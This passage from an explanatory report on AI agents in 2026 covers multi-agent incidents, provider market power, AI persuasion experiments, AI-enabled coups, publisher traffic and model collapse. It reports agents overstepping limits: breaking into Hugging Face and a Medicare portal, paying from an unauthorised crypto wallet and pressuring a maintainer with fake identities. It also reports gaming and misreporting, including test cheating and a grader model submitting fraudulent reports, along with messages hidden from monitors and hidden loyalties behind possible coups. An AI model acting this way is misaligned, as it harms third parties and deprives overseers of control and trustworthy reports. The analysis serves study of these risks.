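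The results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the result does not show that Anthropic's models are generally resistant.

Individual agents do misbehave in ordinary work. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes 24 cases from public sources, most of which METR believes happened during real use. But the best-documented case of misbehaviour spreading through a large group comes from a test.

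### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing open models. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they used an internal software service as a message board to exchange ways to cheat on the test. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July after an outage, which erased the board, but agents soon set up another.

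OpenAI let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

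Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main period of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. This is close to Vaid's 94%, but the groups are not comparable. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and Anderson points out that the ones that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so their peers may have encouraged misbehaviour that had already begun. Some agents read the board and declined to take part.

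Another OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics on 19 June. While researching medical spending, the agent retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, and the Australian prime minister said it was not believed to have accessed any personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September, 83 days after it happened.

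In its *Incident Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, identifies 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in its own research. The actions occurred in 10 of 122 test runs in late July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities to press a volunteer maintainer to approve its malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

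OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, which matches AISI's count only by coincidence. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most happened in May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially blocked it. Another paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet that its testers had not given it. In October, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings.

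Weakened safeguards contributed to the main incidents. OpenAI ran the Hugging Face test with reduced safeguards and without the monitoring it used elsewhere, and the Medicare agent lacked the usual protections of public models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the providers' filters against cyberattacks. In a test by the security company Irregular, a configuration error connected agents to the internet, and they attacked a real website with the same name as their fictional target (OpenAI, 2026).

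Such tests are designed to show what a model can do, so they provide little evidence of how often customers' agents misbehave. When OpenAI repeated its cybersecurity test with the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. But AI companies also use powerful agents internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their customers get, and these agents may have access to much more.

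### Failures that belong to a group

Reid and colleagues warn that some failures arise from how agents interact, so checking each agent separately may not reveal them. One such failure is conformity, in which an agent follows the group against its own instructions. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent paused because its next step seemed unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust instructions from agents that lack the authority to give them.

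Agents' ability to work in a team may contribute to this problem. Anderson writes that OpenAI attributes some of the agents' deference to training in which they took orders from a coordinating agent. In the July attack, one agent became a coordinator without anyone appointing it. Wijk and colleagues found that this agent issued about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that originated with it.

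Groups of agents can also produce more activity than people can follow, which Reid and colleagues call a saturation of oversight. The agents on OpenAI's board sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or roughly ten a minute. Nobody could have reviewed them all before the agents acted on them. Reid and colleagues also list the danger that agents' communication gradually becomes unreadable to people. Many of the messages on the board, for example, were long strings of abbreviations and code names. Agents may also hide messages in harmless-looking text to avoid a monitor.

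Reid and colleagues also worry about groups that take over shared infrastructure or can do things that none of their members can do alone. OpenAI's agents did both to some extent. Their activity overloaded the internal software service on 4 July, and they later gained administrator access to it. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks but gave the others useful information. Wijk and colleagues think even a single long-running agent of similar ability could not have made the same progress.

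A group of agents can do harm even when each agent receives an innocent-looking request. Anderson describes a hacking group that used Claude for cyber espionage in 2025. The hackers split the operation into small tasks and gave them to separate agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed to recognise the pattern because no single task seemed dangerous enough.

Making agents less willing to cooperate would create other problems. In an Anthropic experiment that Anderson reports, agents worked on the same code with slightly different goals, such as converting it to different programming languages. They tried to shut one another down, and some escalated to sabotage. Developers need agents that reject a bad instruction from another agent but can still settle an honest disagreement. Anthropic says it is still very uncertain about how agents behave together at scale.

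### One flaw everywhere, one correction everywhere

A provider's training can turn one agent's cheat into a flaw in every copy of a model. If an automated grader rewards the cheat, training makes similar behaviour more likely in the model's next version. OpenAI found that training had reinforced complex cheating in a run that contributed to the main model behind the Hugging Face attack. In the hospital data case, an automated grader also marked some of the agent's responses as correct.

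But the provider that spread a flaw can correct it just as widely. The lying and cartels in the vending contest disappeared when Anthropic removed certain business training, and training to resist hostile agents, from the development of Claude Opus 4.8. A customer could have told its own agent to be honest, but only Anthropic could change the training. After the July attack, OpenAI isolated the main model involved and extended its monitoring to all reward-based training and all evaluations. As Fortune (2026) noted, OpenAI could still identify the model responsible and control access to it, unlike the developer of an open-weight model.

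A provider can also see patterns that individual operators would miss. Suppose a flaw affects one task in 10,000, and 1,000 companies each give their agents 1,000 tasks a month. Each company can expect one failure every ten months, and its chance of seeing more than one in a given month is only about 0.5%, so it would probably dismiss a failure as a fluke. The provider, with access to all the companies' records, could find about 100 failures in the first month.

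Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI uses this advantage. A model analyses users' responses to ChatGPT to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI also reviews the actions of its business customers' agents. Its page *Misalignment monitoring* explains that OpenAI can stop a conversation if an agent seems to be misreading its instructions and is about to take a consequential action. The same page warns that the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate work. A bad rule in such a monitor could therefore interrupt agents at many companies at once.

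The value of this wide view depends on how fast the provider acts. In the example above, about ten tasks would go wrong if the provider fixed the flaw within three days, and about 280 if it took twelve weeks. OpenAI's record in 2026 was often closer to the slow case. One of its teams had noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled the outage in July did not know how serious this was. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alert.

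OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the relevant activity more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, though OpenAI improved the monitor with hindsight. Since similar models share mistakes, Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from another family. The provider may also have reasons not to publicise what it finds. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that US transparency laws did not cover these incidents and that voluntary disclosure has its limits.

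Correcting a model does not remove what its agents have already put into shared systems. In AISI's tests, one agent left accounts and instructions on a public site, and later agents found and used them. AISI worked with GitHub, which operates the site, to remove what the agents had left. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol picked up an access credential that another company's agent had left in public. A recall by either provider would have stopped only that provider's agents.

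## What power does control over agents give?

Control over agents could give providers power over buyers, sellers and perhaps voters. In the incidents of 2026, agents did things their providers had not intended, but an agent can also harm its user by doing what its provider intends, for example by steering her to a shop that pays the provider a commission.

### From a list of links to a purchase

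A search engine usually shows ten links on its first page and leaves the choice to the user. An agent asked for a product shows only a few options, according to the Autorité de la concurrence, and its provider sets the number. The user can ask for more, but she does not know what the agent left out. Sellers tell the authority that they struggle to understand how agents choose.

An agent that can act takes over more of the decision than one that only recommends. Sine (2026), in *Don't Let AI Become the Internet's Gatekeeper*, points out that agents will do both. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which registers website names and has an interest in keeping business on the open web. If the traveller in the rebooking example lets her agent buy any flight within her budget, she may never see a cheaper one that it passed over.

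Automatic reordering can make a bad choice last. Companies told the French authority that agents may keep buying the same product without checking whether its price has risen or a better one has appeared. Suppose an agent reorders coffee every two weeks, and the brand costs $3 more than an equivalent one. The user pays an extra $78 a year for a brand she chose only once or never chose herself.

Letting an agent make these decisions saves the user from reading dozens of product pages. One agent provider also told the authority that small shops can compete with large ones if the agent looks only at how well an offer fits the request. Whether small shops can compete depends on how the agent finds its information.

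### The French shopping experiment

The Autorité de la concurrence tested two agents, ChatGPT and Gemini, with web search switched on between 20 and 30 May 2026. Its staff used software to write 350 questions from imaginary shoppers and then checked them by hand. Electronics, household appliances and transport had 100 questions each, and hotels had 50. The staff followed each electronics and appliance question with a second one asking for priced offers from French retailers, which made 200 follow-ups.

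On the first questions, ChatGPT consulted the discussion site Reddit 306 times out of 350 but cited it only twice. It consulted Wikipedia 112 times and cited it seven times. Gemini consulted YouTube most often, for 68 questions, followed by the retailer Cdiscount with 66. Its answers had no citations, so the authority could record only the sites Gemini had consulted.

The follow-ups sent both agents to shops and price-comparison sites, though to different ones:

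| Site | Consulted by ChatGPT | Cited by ChatGPT | Consulted by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit (discussion) | 171 | 0 | at most 29 |
| Darty (retailer) | 68 | 52 | 84 |
| Fnac (retailer) | 53 | 41 | 99 |
| Boulanger (retailer) | 47 | 42 | 87 |
| Idealo (price comparison) | 32 | 14 | 174 |
| Cdiscount (retailer) | at most 24 | not reported | 125 |

*Number of follow-up questions, out of 200.*

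Part of the difference comes from how the agents search. ChatGPT ran four web searches for almost every question and often translated the French into English first, which led it to English-language sites. Gemini ran 2.8 searches on average for a first question and more than six for a follow-up. For questions about transport, ChatGPT drew on 42 sites and Gemini on 112. A shop can therefore be prominent in one agent's answers and absent from another's even if nobody meant to favour or exclude it.

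The experiment also shows that users cannot tell from the citations alone what an agent has read. However, an agent can read a page without relying on it. ChatGPT may have opened many Reddit threads and found nothing useful in them.

Gemini often consulted YouTube, which Google owns, but this is not necessarily favouritism. YouTube has a great many product reviews, and ChatGPT also consulted it, for 30 questions. When the staff asked for actual offers, YouTube dropped out of Gemini's ten most consulted sites, and Idealo, which competes with Google's own shopping service, came first.

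The authority warns that its results are not statistically significant and only illustrate how such agents work. It used the versions of ChatGPT and Gemini that software developers connect to. It notes that the consumer version of Gemini seems to build in more of Google's own services, so any favouritism would be more likely to appear there. The authority also recorded sources but did not check whether the recommended products were good value, so its results do not show whether either agent served shoppers badly.

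### Favouritism, fees and personal prices

A provider that also sells hotel rooms, maps or groceries has a motive to let its agent favour them, a practice competition lawyers call self-preferencing. It could rank its own service first, give it a smoother connection to the agent, or refuse to carry competing apps. A provider without such services could do the same for a partner. OpenAI and another provider told the Autorité de la concurrence that advertisements cannot affect the agent's answers because a separate system handles them. The inquiry made no similar finding about partnerships.

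Providers can also charge sellers for access to users. According to PPC Land, a news site about online marketing, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in January 2026. The French authority reports that showing an ad a thousand times cost $60 at first and $25 by April, while a click cost between $3 and $5. At $4 a click, a shop that sells to one visitor in twenty pays $80 per sale, which it must recover from its customers. The fall in price suggests that advertisers could still refuse to pay what OpenAI first asked. They would find it harder to refuse if most customers came through one agent.

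Users may also find it harder to tell advice from advertising. One format being tested lets a user click on an advertisement and start a conversation with the advertiser. EU law requires platforms to label advertising clearly, but some respondents worry that users will mistake such a conversation for more of the agent's own advice.

Providers also have power over what companies pay to use agents. When providers moved from flat subscriptions to charging by use, some companies found that their bills could double or triple. The change had a legitimate reason, since agents are expensive to run. But the French authority notes that it could be abusive for a provider to offer a low price until companies depend on its agents and then raise it.

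Agents could also help sellers set a separate price for each person. The traveller told her agent to pay "at most $200 more" for a new flight. If a seat normally costs $120 extra and the airline learns her limit, it can charge $195 and the agent can accept without breaking her instructions. An ordinary shop has to guess what a customer would pay, whereas an agent may know her budget, her deadline and what she bought last time. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, expects extreme forms of such pricing if a few firms dominate the market, though this prediction depends on whether the provider passes on what the agent knows.

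### Refusing service

The most direct way to use control is to refuse access to a model. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* argues that new companies cannot compete in fields such as email and coding if their model suppliers sell rival products and can cut them off at will. The supplier may never have to cut anyone off, because a start-up that fears losing its model has reason to stay out of its supplier's main business.

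An agent's refusals can also affect individual users. A website can usually punish someone only after they break its rules. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) argues that a company can build its rules into an agent, which then refuses to take the forbidden step. This is useful for preventing fraud but harmful when the rule is unfair. The more a user does through one agent, the more a single rule can block.

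Large sellers can also refuse to deal with agents. Amazon has blocked agents from Google, Meta, Perplexity and OpenAI from its shop, and in October 2025 it demanded that Perplexity stop sending its agent there in disguise. Amazon said it needed to know which visitors were agents to protect its customers' data and experience, while Perplexity accused it of protecting its advertising income. In March 2026 a US court barred Perplexity's agent from buying on Amazon for its users, but by July the order had been suspended during an appeal. A provider is therefore unlikely to dictate terms to Amazon. United Airlines has also banned unauthorised agents, which suggests that other large sellers can resist providers too. But a small shop that blocked ChatGPT would hurt itself more than it hurt OpenAI.

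### Can control over agents sway voters?

*Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, a November 2026 report from the Open Markets Institute, a US anti-monopoly group, extends these worries to democracy. Colville, who worked on the report, explains the reasoning. Providers want their agents to become the one place where people shop, read news, write to friends and deal with the government. If a few companies succeed, they can decide which political information people see. They can also threaten to withhold services people need, and a government with influence over the companies can do the same. Competition would limit such abuse, because users could leave, but Google, Microsoft and Meta can tie their agents to products people already use every day.

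Researchers have tested part of this argument, the claim that AI can change political opinions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped to choose the topics and had about eight paid hours to prepare, but the AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further.

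The AI's main advantage seems to have been volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders had made things up.

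The AI could also persuade people to act. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's effect on opinions faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later. The participants had also agreed to a persuasive conversation, which lasted a median of 14 minutes. A provider that wanted to influence an election would have to reach people who had opened ChatGPT for other reasons, such as fixing a spreadsheet.

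Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to that. They built a chatbot and paid people to use it regularly. After four weeks of normal use, they divided 3,160 participants into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

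The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, while the one open conversation moved it by 21 points. The 95% confidence interval for the covert persuasion runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on this measure could be zero, though a more sensitive index of three questions did show a small effect.

The covert message never reached 40% of the group, even though the researchers had chosen basic income because it comes up easily in talk about jobs and money. After the first five weeks, they also added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Velez and colleagues estimate that the message's effect on people who received it was about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, probably because a passing remark persuades less than a sustained argument. People who had more of these conversations did not change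 their minds more.

A small effect could still matter in a close election. Suppose 30% of voters use one provider's agent, and it persuades 1% of them to switch from one candidate to the other. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by 0.6 percentage points. But voters usually have firmer views about candidates than about basic income, so the real effect would probably be smaller.

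The study may also understate what a determined company could do. The researchers gave the chatbot a cautious instruction and did not train the model to be persuasive. They also tested only the effect of arguments. An agent that picks someone's news every morning could leave out a scandal without arguing for a candidate, and neither experiment measured the effect of such omissions. Neither tested threats to withhold services, which would not depend on changing anyone's mind.

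Hackenburg and colleagues point to another source of power. If every campaign relies on persuasive AI, the companies that make it can decide which positions it will argue for. The companies would still have that power if all campaigns had equal access to the AI.

### What holds providers back

Agents are still a minor route to shops. They send less than 5% of the traffic that French online retailers receive, according to the Autorité de la concurrence, which gives a forecast of nearly 25% by 2030. PPC Land reports that Walmart's customers were about a third as likely to complete a purchase inside ChatGPT as when they followed a link to the shop. Shops also kept direct access to many customers after search engines and comparison sites appeared. In the first half of 2024, about 48% of visits to French online shops came without any intermediary.

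Traffic is an imperfect measure, however, because a user may take an agent's advice and then type in the shop's address herself, which counts as a direct visit. An agent that completes the purchase may send no visitor.

Some providers have decided against advertising. PPC Land reports that Perplexity ended its advertising trials in early 2026 because it feared losing its users' trust, and that Anthropic announced in February that it would keep Claude free of advertisements. These decisions remove one conflict of interest, but companies can reverse them, and an agent without advertisements could still favour its maker's other products.

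Reputation gives providers a more lasting reason for restraint, but only if users notice the bias. The experiment by Velez and colleagues is encouraging, because users of the covertly persuasive chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They did not use it measurably less during the study, perhaps because the researchers were paying them. In May 2025, people noticed at once when xAI's chatbot Grok began to insert claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Subtler bias, such as listing a hotel second instead of first, is much harder to notice.

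Rival agents help with this problem. A user who distrusts her agent can ask another one the same question, and the French experiment suggests that its answer would be based on different sources. That check is practical when buying a laptop or booking a holiday, but few people would repeat it for every weekly grocery order.

### Agents that serve only their user

Kapoor and colleagues propose removing the conflict of interest instead of restraining it. They describe an intermediary by whom it represents, whose interests it advances, and how far it shapes the dealings between the two sides. A lawyer represents one client and should advance that client's interests. A large online platform stands between buyers and sellers, profits from both, and writes the rules for their dealings. Kapoor and colleagues expect most agents to work like the platform by default, because the companies with the most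 users, data and money have reason to build such "platform agents".

Their alternative is the "agent advocate", which acts only for its user, as a lawyer should. It could run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud, so that no platform sees the user's data. It could gather posts from several social networks into one feed without ads, or join people who use different messaging services in one group chat. If buyer and seller each had an advocate, they could deal directly, and a platform would have less chance to take a share.

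Building such agents is difficult. The advocate needs a capable model that a platform cannot withdraw, so Kapoor and colleagues want governments to support open-weight models and affordable computing power. The advocate also needs access to websites whose owners may prefer to keep it out. When two advocates trade, someone has to confirm whom each one represents and deal with fraud. Kapoor and colleagues suggest digital credentials for agents and independent clearing houses like those that handle card payments.

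Kapoor and colleagues also consider several objections. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an agent is loyal to its user. A company that starts with a loyal agent may later find it more profitable to sell access to its users. Many people may prefer the convenience of a large company's agent, and earlier attempts to decentralise the internet often failed. They reply that agents can fall between the two kinds, and that moving part of the way towards advocates would still help. An advocate can also be useful to its first user, unlike a new social network.

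A smaller step would be to tell users whom an agent works for. The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, a June 2026 report by Sally Hubbard, argues that policymakers should require agents to work for their users or, failing that, make sure users understand when an agent is working for a company. Disclosure is easier to achieve than loyalty to users, but it does little for someone who has no better agent to switch to.

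### Could a small group seize a state?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that an agent that obeys only its user can be dangerous if the user is a president or a general. Seizing a state has always required many soldiers to follow orders and many officials to keep the government running, so a coup can collapse if enough of them refuse. If AI can do their work, whoever controls the AI needs far fewer people to cooperate.

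A leader could seize power openly by replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone inside an AI company could do it secretly by training a hidden loyalty into a model that the army and ministries later adopt, and that loyalty might carry over to the successors the model helps to build. A small group could also keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan a takeover, break into computers and design weapons.

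The argument rests on demanding assumptions. AI would have to match or surpass experts in fields such as military strategy and hacking. For the first two routes, governments would also have to give it real authority over weapons and administration, with nobody able to block its orders. A hidden loyalty would have to survive every test. The group would need a lead in AI large enough that nobody could use comparable systems to stop it. Rivalry among the leading companies makes such a lead less likely today, though Davidson and colleagues think one could grow quickly if AI speeds up its own development.

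No experiment can test the whole argument. The weak results of covert persuasion give little reassurance, because a coup of this kind does not need public support. Control is already a practical issue. In the dispute over Claude at the Pentagon, neither the government nor Anthropic was willing to let the other make the final decision on how the model was used.

Concentration has mixed effects on this risk. If only three companies have the most capable systems, fewer people could attempt a takeover, but those people have fewer rivals able to stop them. Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI to refuse to help with coups, checking models for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to the most advanced systems. Sharing access would keep any single group from having abilities that everyone else lacked, without changing the number of developers.

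## Can the ecosystem renew what it runs on?

Even providers that never misuse their control could weaken the ecosystem by using up what their agents depend on. Agents need a steady supply of new and varied writing and data from people, and companies that can afford to keep the models running.

### Fewer visits to the sites behind the answers

Many websites earn money from visitors, who see advertisements, subscribe or buy something. For two decades search engines used these sites' pages and sent visitors in return. Google's AI Overviews change this exchange by putting a model-written answer above the links, so the user may not need to open any of them. According to figures quoted in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026), overviews appeared on 43% of US searches by July 2026, up from 15% a year earlier.

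Agarwal and Sen (2026) measured how Google's AI overviews affect clicks in a randomised experiment, *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer, and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. For 396 of them, Google looked as it always did. For another 374, the extension removed every overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. More than 95% of the people in these two groups noticed no change or were unsure. The remaining participants were assigned to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, but so many of them dropped out that their results are only suggestive.

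PPC Land gives the figures from the paper's June revision, which covers 68,089 searches by the two main groups. On searches that triggered an overview, people averaged 0.62 clicks to outside websites per search when the extension hid the overview and 0.37 when they could see it, a fall of 39.8%. The share of these searches with no visit to an outside site rose from 54% to 73%. On searches that triggered no overview, the two groups behaved alike, as expected if the overviews caused the difference. People who saw overviews were no more satisfied with their searches. They also stayed no longer on the sites they opened, although Google has said that the remaining clicks are of higher quality. Liu cites a second randomised experiment that also found a drop of about 40% in clicks.

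The 39.8% applies only to searches with an overview, which were about 41% of the total. The group that saw overviews made 0.53 outside clicks per search overall. Overviews removed 0.25 clicks from each search where they appeared, or about 0.10 per search across the total, so total clicks from Google fell by roughly 16%. That loss will grow if Google shows overviews more often.

The experiment cannot show whether publishers will survive. It did not measure their revenue, and two weeks is too short to see how they adapt. It also left out phones, and its "outside websites" include shops and hobby pages as well as newspapers.

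Longer records show large losses of search traffic but smaller losses overall. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports data from Chartbeat, a company that measures traffic for thousands of publishers. Over two years, visits from search engines fell by 60% for small publishers and 22% for large ones. Total page views fell by 6% between 2024 and 2025, which Chartbeat considers normal for a year without major elections. Publishers made up some of the loss through email, apps and readers who came to them directly. Chatbots supplied less than 1% of page views.

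Company results are just as mixed. People Inc., which owns *People* and Allrecipes, lost 18% of its web sessions in the first quarter of 2026, yet its digital revenue grew by 8%, according to Digiday's *Publishers cautiously count AI licensing as notable revenue amid programmatic strain* (2026). *The New York Times* added 420,000 digital subscribers in the third quarter, according to Katz's *New York Times Faces AI Questions as Digital Subscriber Growth Shines* (2026). USA Today Co. did worse, with third-quarter revenue down 7.4%, according to Editor and Publisher's *USA TODAY announces $100 million cost-cutting program as quarterly revenue falls 7.4%*. AI is only one possible cause. In the spring, the company's managers blamed changes to Google Discover, a feed of recommended articles, more than AI Overviews.

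Lower traffic matters for the ecosystem if people then produce less, but there is less evidence on whether they do. Liu cites a study of a stock image marketplace where sales of non-AI images fell by 28% after the marketplace admitted AI-generated ones. Another study found that AI Overviews increased activity in the Reddit communities they can cite. People who write for conversation or reputation may keep writing without the income that a local newspaper needs.

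### Can licensing replace the visits?

A publisher could respond by withholding its articles. Until 2026, a site that withheld its articles from Google's overviews also lost visitors from the ordinary search results. After an order from the UK's competition regulator, Google added a setting that removes this penalty, and opened it to every site on 31 August. Liu found that almost no sites used it. A week after it opened to all sites, AI Overviews still cited more than 99.5% of 14,871 sites that already blocked AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. The share of uncited sites had not risen by mid-November. Liu could not see which sites used the setting and had to infer opt-outs from missing citations, but this method would tend to overcount them.

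Staying in Google's overviews makes sense for each site, even if overviews harm all of them. If one site leaves, Google can answer from another source and the overview still appears. The site then loses the few clicks its citations bring, without getting back the visitors it lost to the overview.

Some publishers receive money instead. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI is reportedly worth $250 million over five years, and Amazon pays *The New York Times* about $20 million a year, according to *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* (Price, 2026). Publishers are still signing new deals. On 30 November, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reported one that covers several years. *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's licensing revenue rose by 49% to $52.7 million while its digital advertising fell by 8%. The licensing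 increase is about $17 million over a year earlier, though some of the company's licensing income comes from sources other than AI.

These payments reach few publishers. OpenAI has agreements with about 35, and Price notes that local newspapers, regional broadcasters and publishers in languages other than English are largely absent from the market. The small publishers that have lost the most search traffic are therefore also the least likely to have a licence. A licence does not protect traffic either. During 2025, the click-through rate from AI services to publishers with agreements fell from 8.8% to 1.3%. Agarwal and Sen add that a licence fee cannot replace what a publisher gains by knowing its readers, some of whom later subscribe.

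The large deals may also be becoming less common. *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (Pachal, 2026) describes a shift from lump sums to payment for each use. Google is testing a scheme that pays when an article contributes "significantly" to an answer. Participating publishers see a monthly sum but no explanation of how Google calculated it, according to *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026). Payment per use also doesn't cover part of what publishers supply. In one analysis that Pachal cites, only about 15% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved appeared in its answers, but the others may have given the model useful background on the subject.

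A single page may earn very little when access is sold in bulk. Exa, which crawls the web and sells the results to AI developers, charges $1 for 1,000 pages of full text. The *Financial Times* says one trial account tried to open about a million of its articles in eight hours. At Exa's price, those articles would have cost $1,000. Publishers complain that such resellers pay them nothing. Small publishers might get better terms by selling together. In November, Yahoo became the first customer of one such scheme, the Internet Licensing Collective (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*), but it is too new to judge.

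### When models learn from models

If people publish less, a growing share of new text will come from models, and developers may train the next models on it. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used its output to train a second model, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

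Model collapse can occur when each new model learns from the previous model's output. Rare cases disappear first, because each model sees only a limited sample of that output. Suppose 2 documents in a collection of 1,000 describe a rare disease. A model that learns this frequency perfectly and writes 1,000 new documents has a 13.5% chance of never mentioning the disease. If none of the new documents mention it, the next model cannot learn about it. If each later model repeats this process, the chance that the disease has vanished by the fifth generation is about 54%. Later, the models' output becomes narrow and loses most of its resemblance to the original data.

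The worst results came when each generation's output replaced all the earlier data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original data at each step, the models got only slightly worse. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) kept all the earlier data and added each generation's output to it, which prevented collapse in experiments with children's stories, molecules and pictures of faces.

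A simple example shows why. Suppose each model estimates one number, such as people's average height, and every new batch of data adds a random error with variance σ². If each batch replaces the last, the errors pile up, and after n generations the variance is nσ². If the developer keeps all n batches, the new one is only 1/n of the data:

new estimate = old estimate + (new error)/n

The total variance is then

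σ² × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds about 1.645σ². After 100 generations, replacement has multiplied the original variance by 100, while accumulation has increased it by less than two thirds. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar limit for linear regression, a standard method of fitting a line to data.

Later work complicates this picture. Training on all the accumulated data takes more computation as the data grow, so *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) tested giving each model a fixed-size sample of them. The models still got worse, but slowly. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob and colleagues, 2025) proves that in some regression problems, as little as one synthetic example in 1,000 can stop a model from improving, however much data it gets. This is consistent with the limit on errors, since a model's error can stay small and still stop shrinking.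 *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) counts eight definitions of collapse in the literature and argues that developers can easily avoid several of the worst scenarios.

A sudden collapse of leading models therefore seems unlikely, since their developers can keep old data and filter new data. But an archive from 2022 contains nothing about a disease discovered in 2026, so developers still need people to report new things. They may also find it harder to get the best reports. Liu cites two 2026 studies that found that reputable news sites block AI crawlers several times as often as sites that spread misinformation. Established providers have an advantage because they collected much of the web before it filled with synthetic text and so many sites blocked crawlers.

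### Different models, similar answers

Variety can also shrink without repeated training. The correlated errors were measured on test questions with a right answer, but many requests have no single right answer. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 such requests from real users and studied how more than 70 language models responded.

In one example, the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and took 50 answers from each. Nearly all 1,250 answers described time as a river or, less often, a weaver. The researchers also compared the models' answers to 100 requests by converting each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The average similarity between two different models ranged from 71% to 82%. DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models even used some of the same phrases to describe a phone case, though the companies are rivals in different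 countries.

Some of this similarity is unavoidable because two answers to the same request share a subject. The models are also more than a year old, and an agent that knows its user's history may give a more individual answer. But a user who tries a second provider for fresh ideas may get fewer than she expects.

Search results show a similar pattern. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) compared AI and traditional search across 2.8 million results from 2024 and 2025. The AI answers were less varied in every category of information, and they cited fewer highly credible sources and more low-credibility ones. If people copy these answers into their own articles, later models will learn from human pages that are already less varied.

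### Agents sold at a loss

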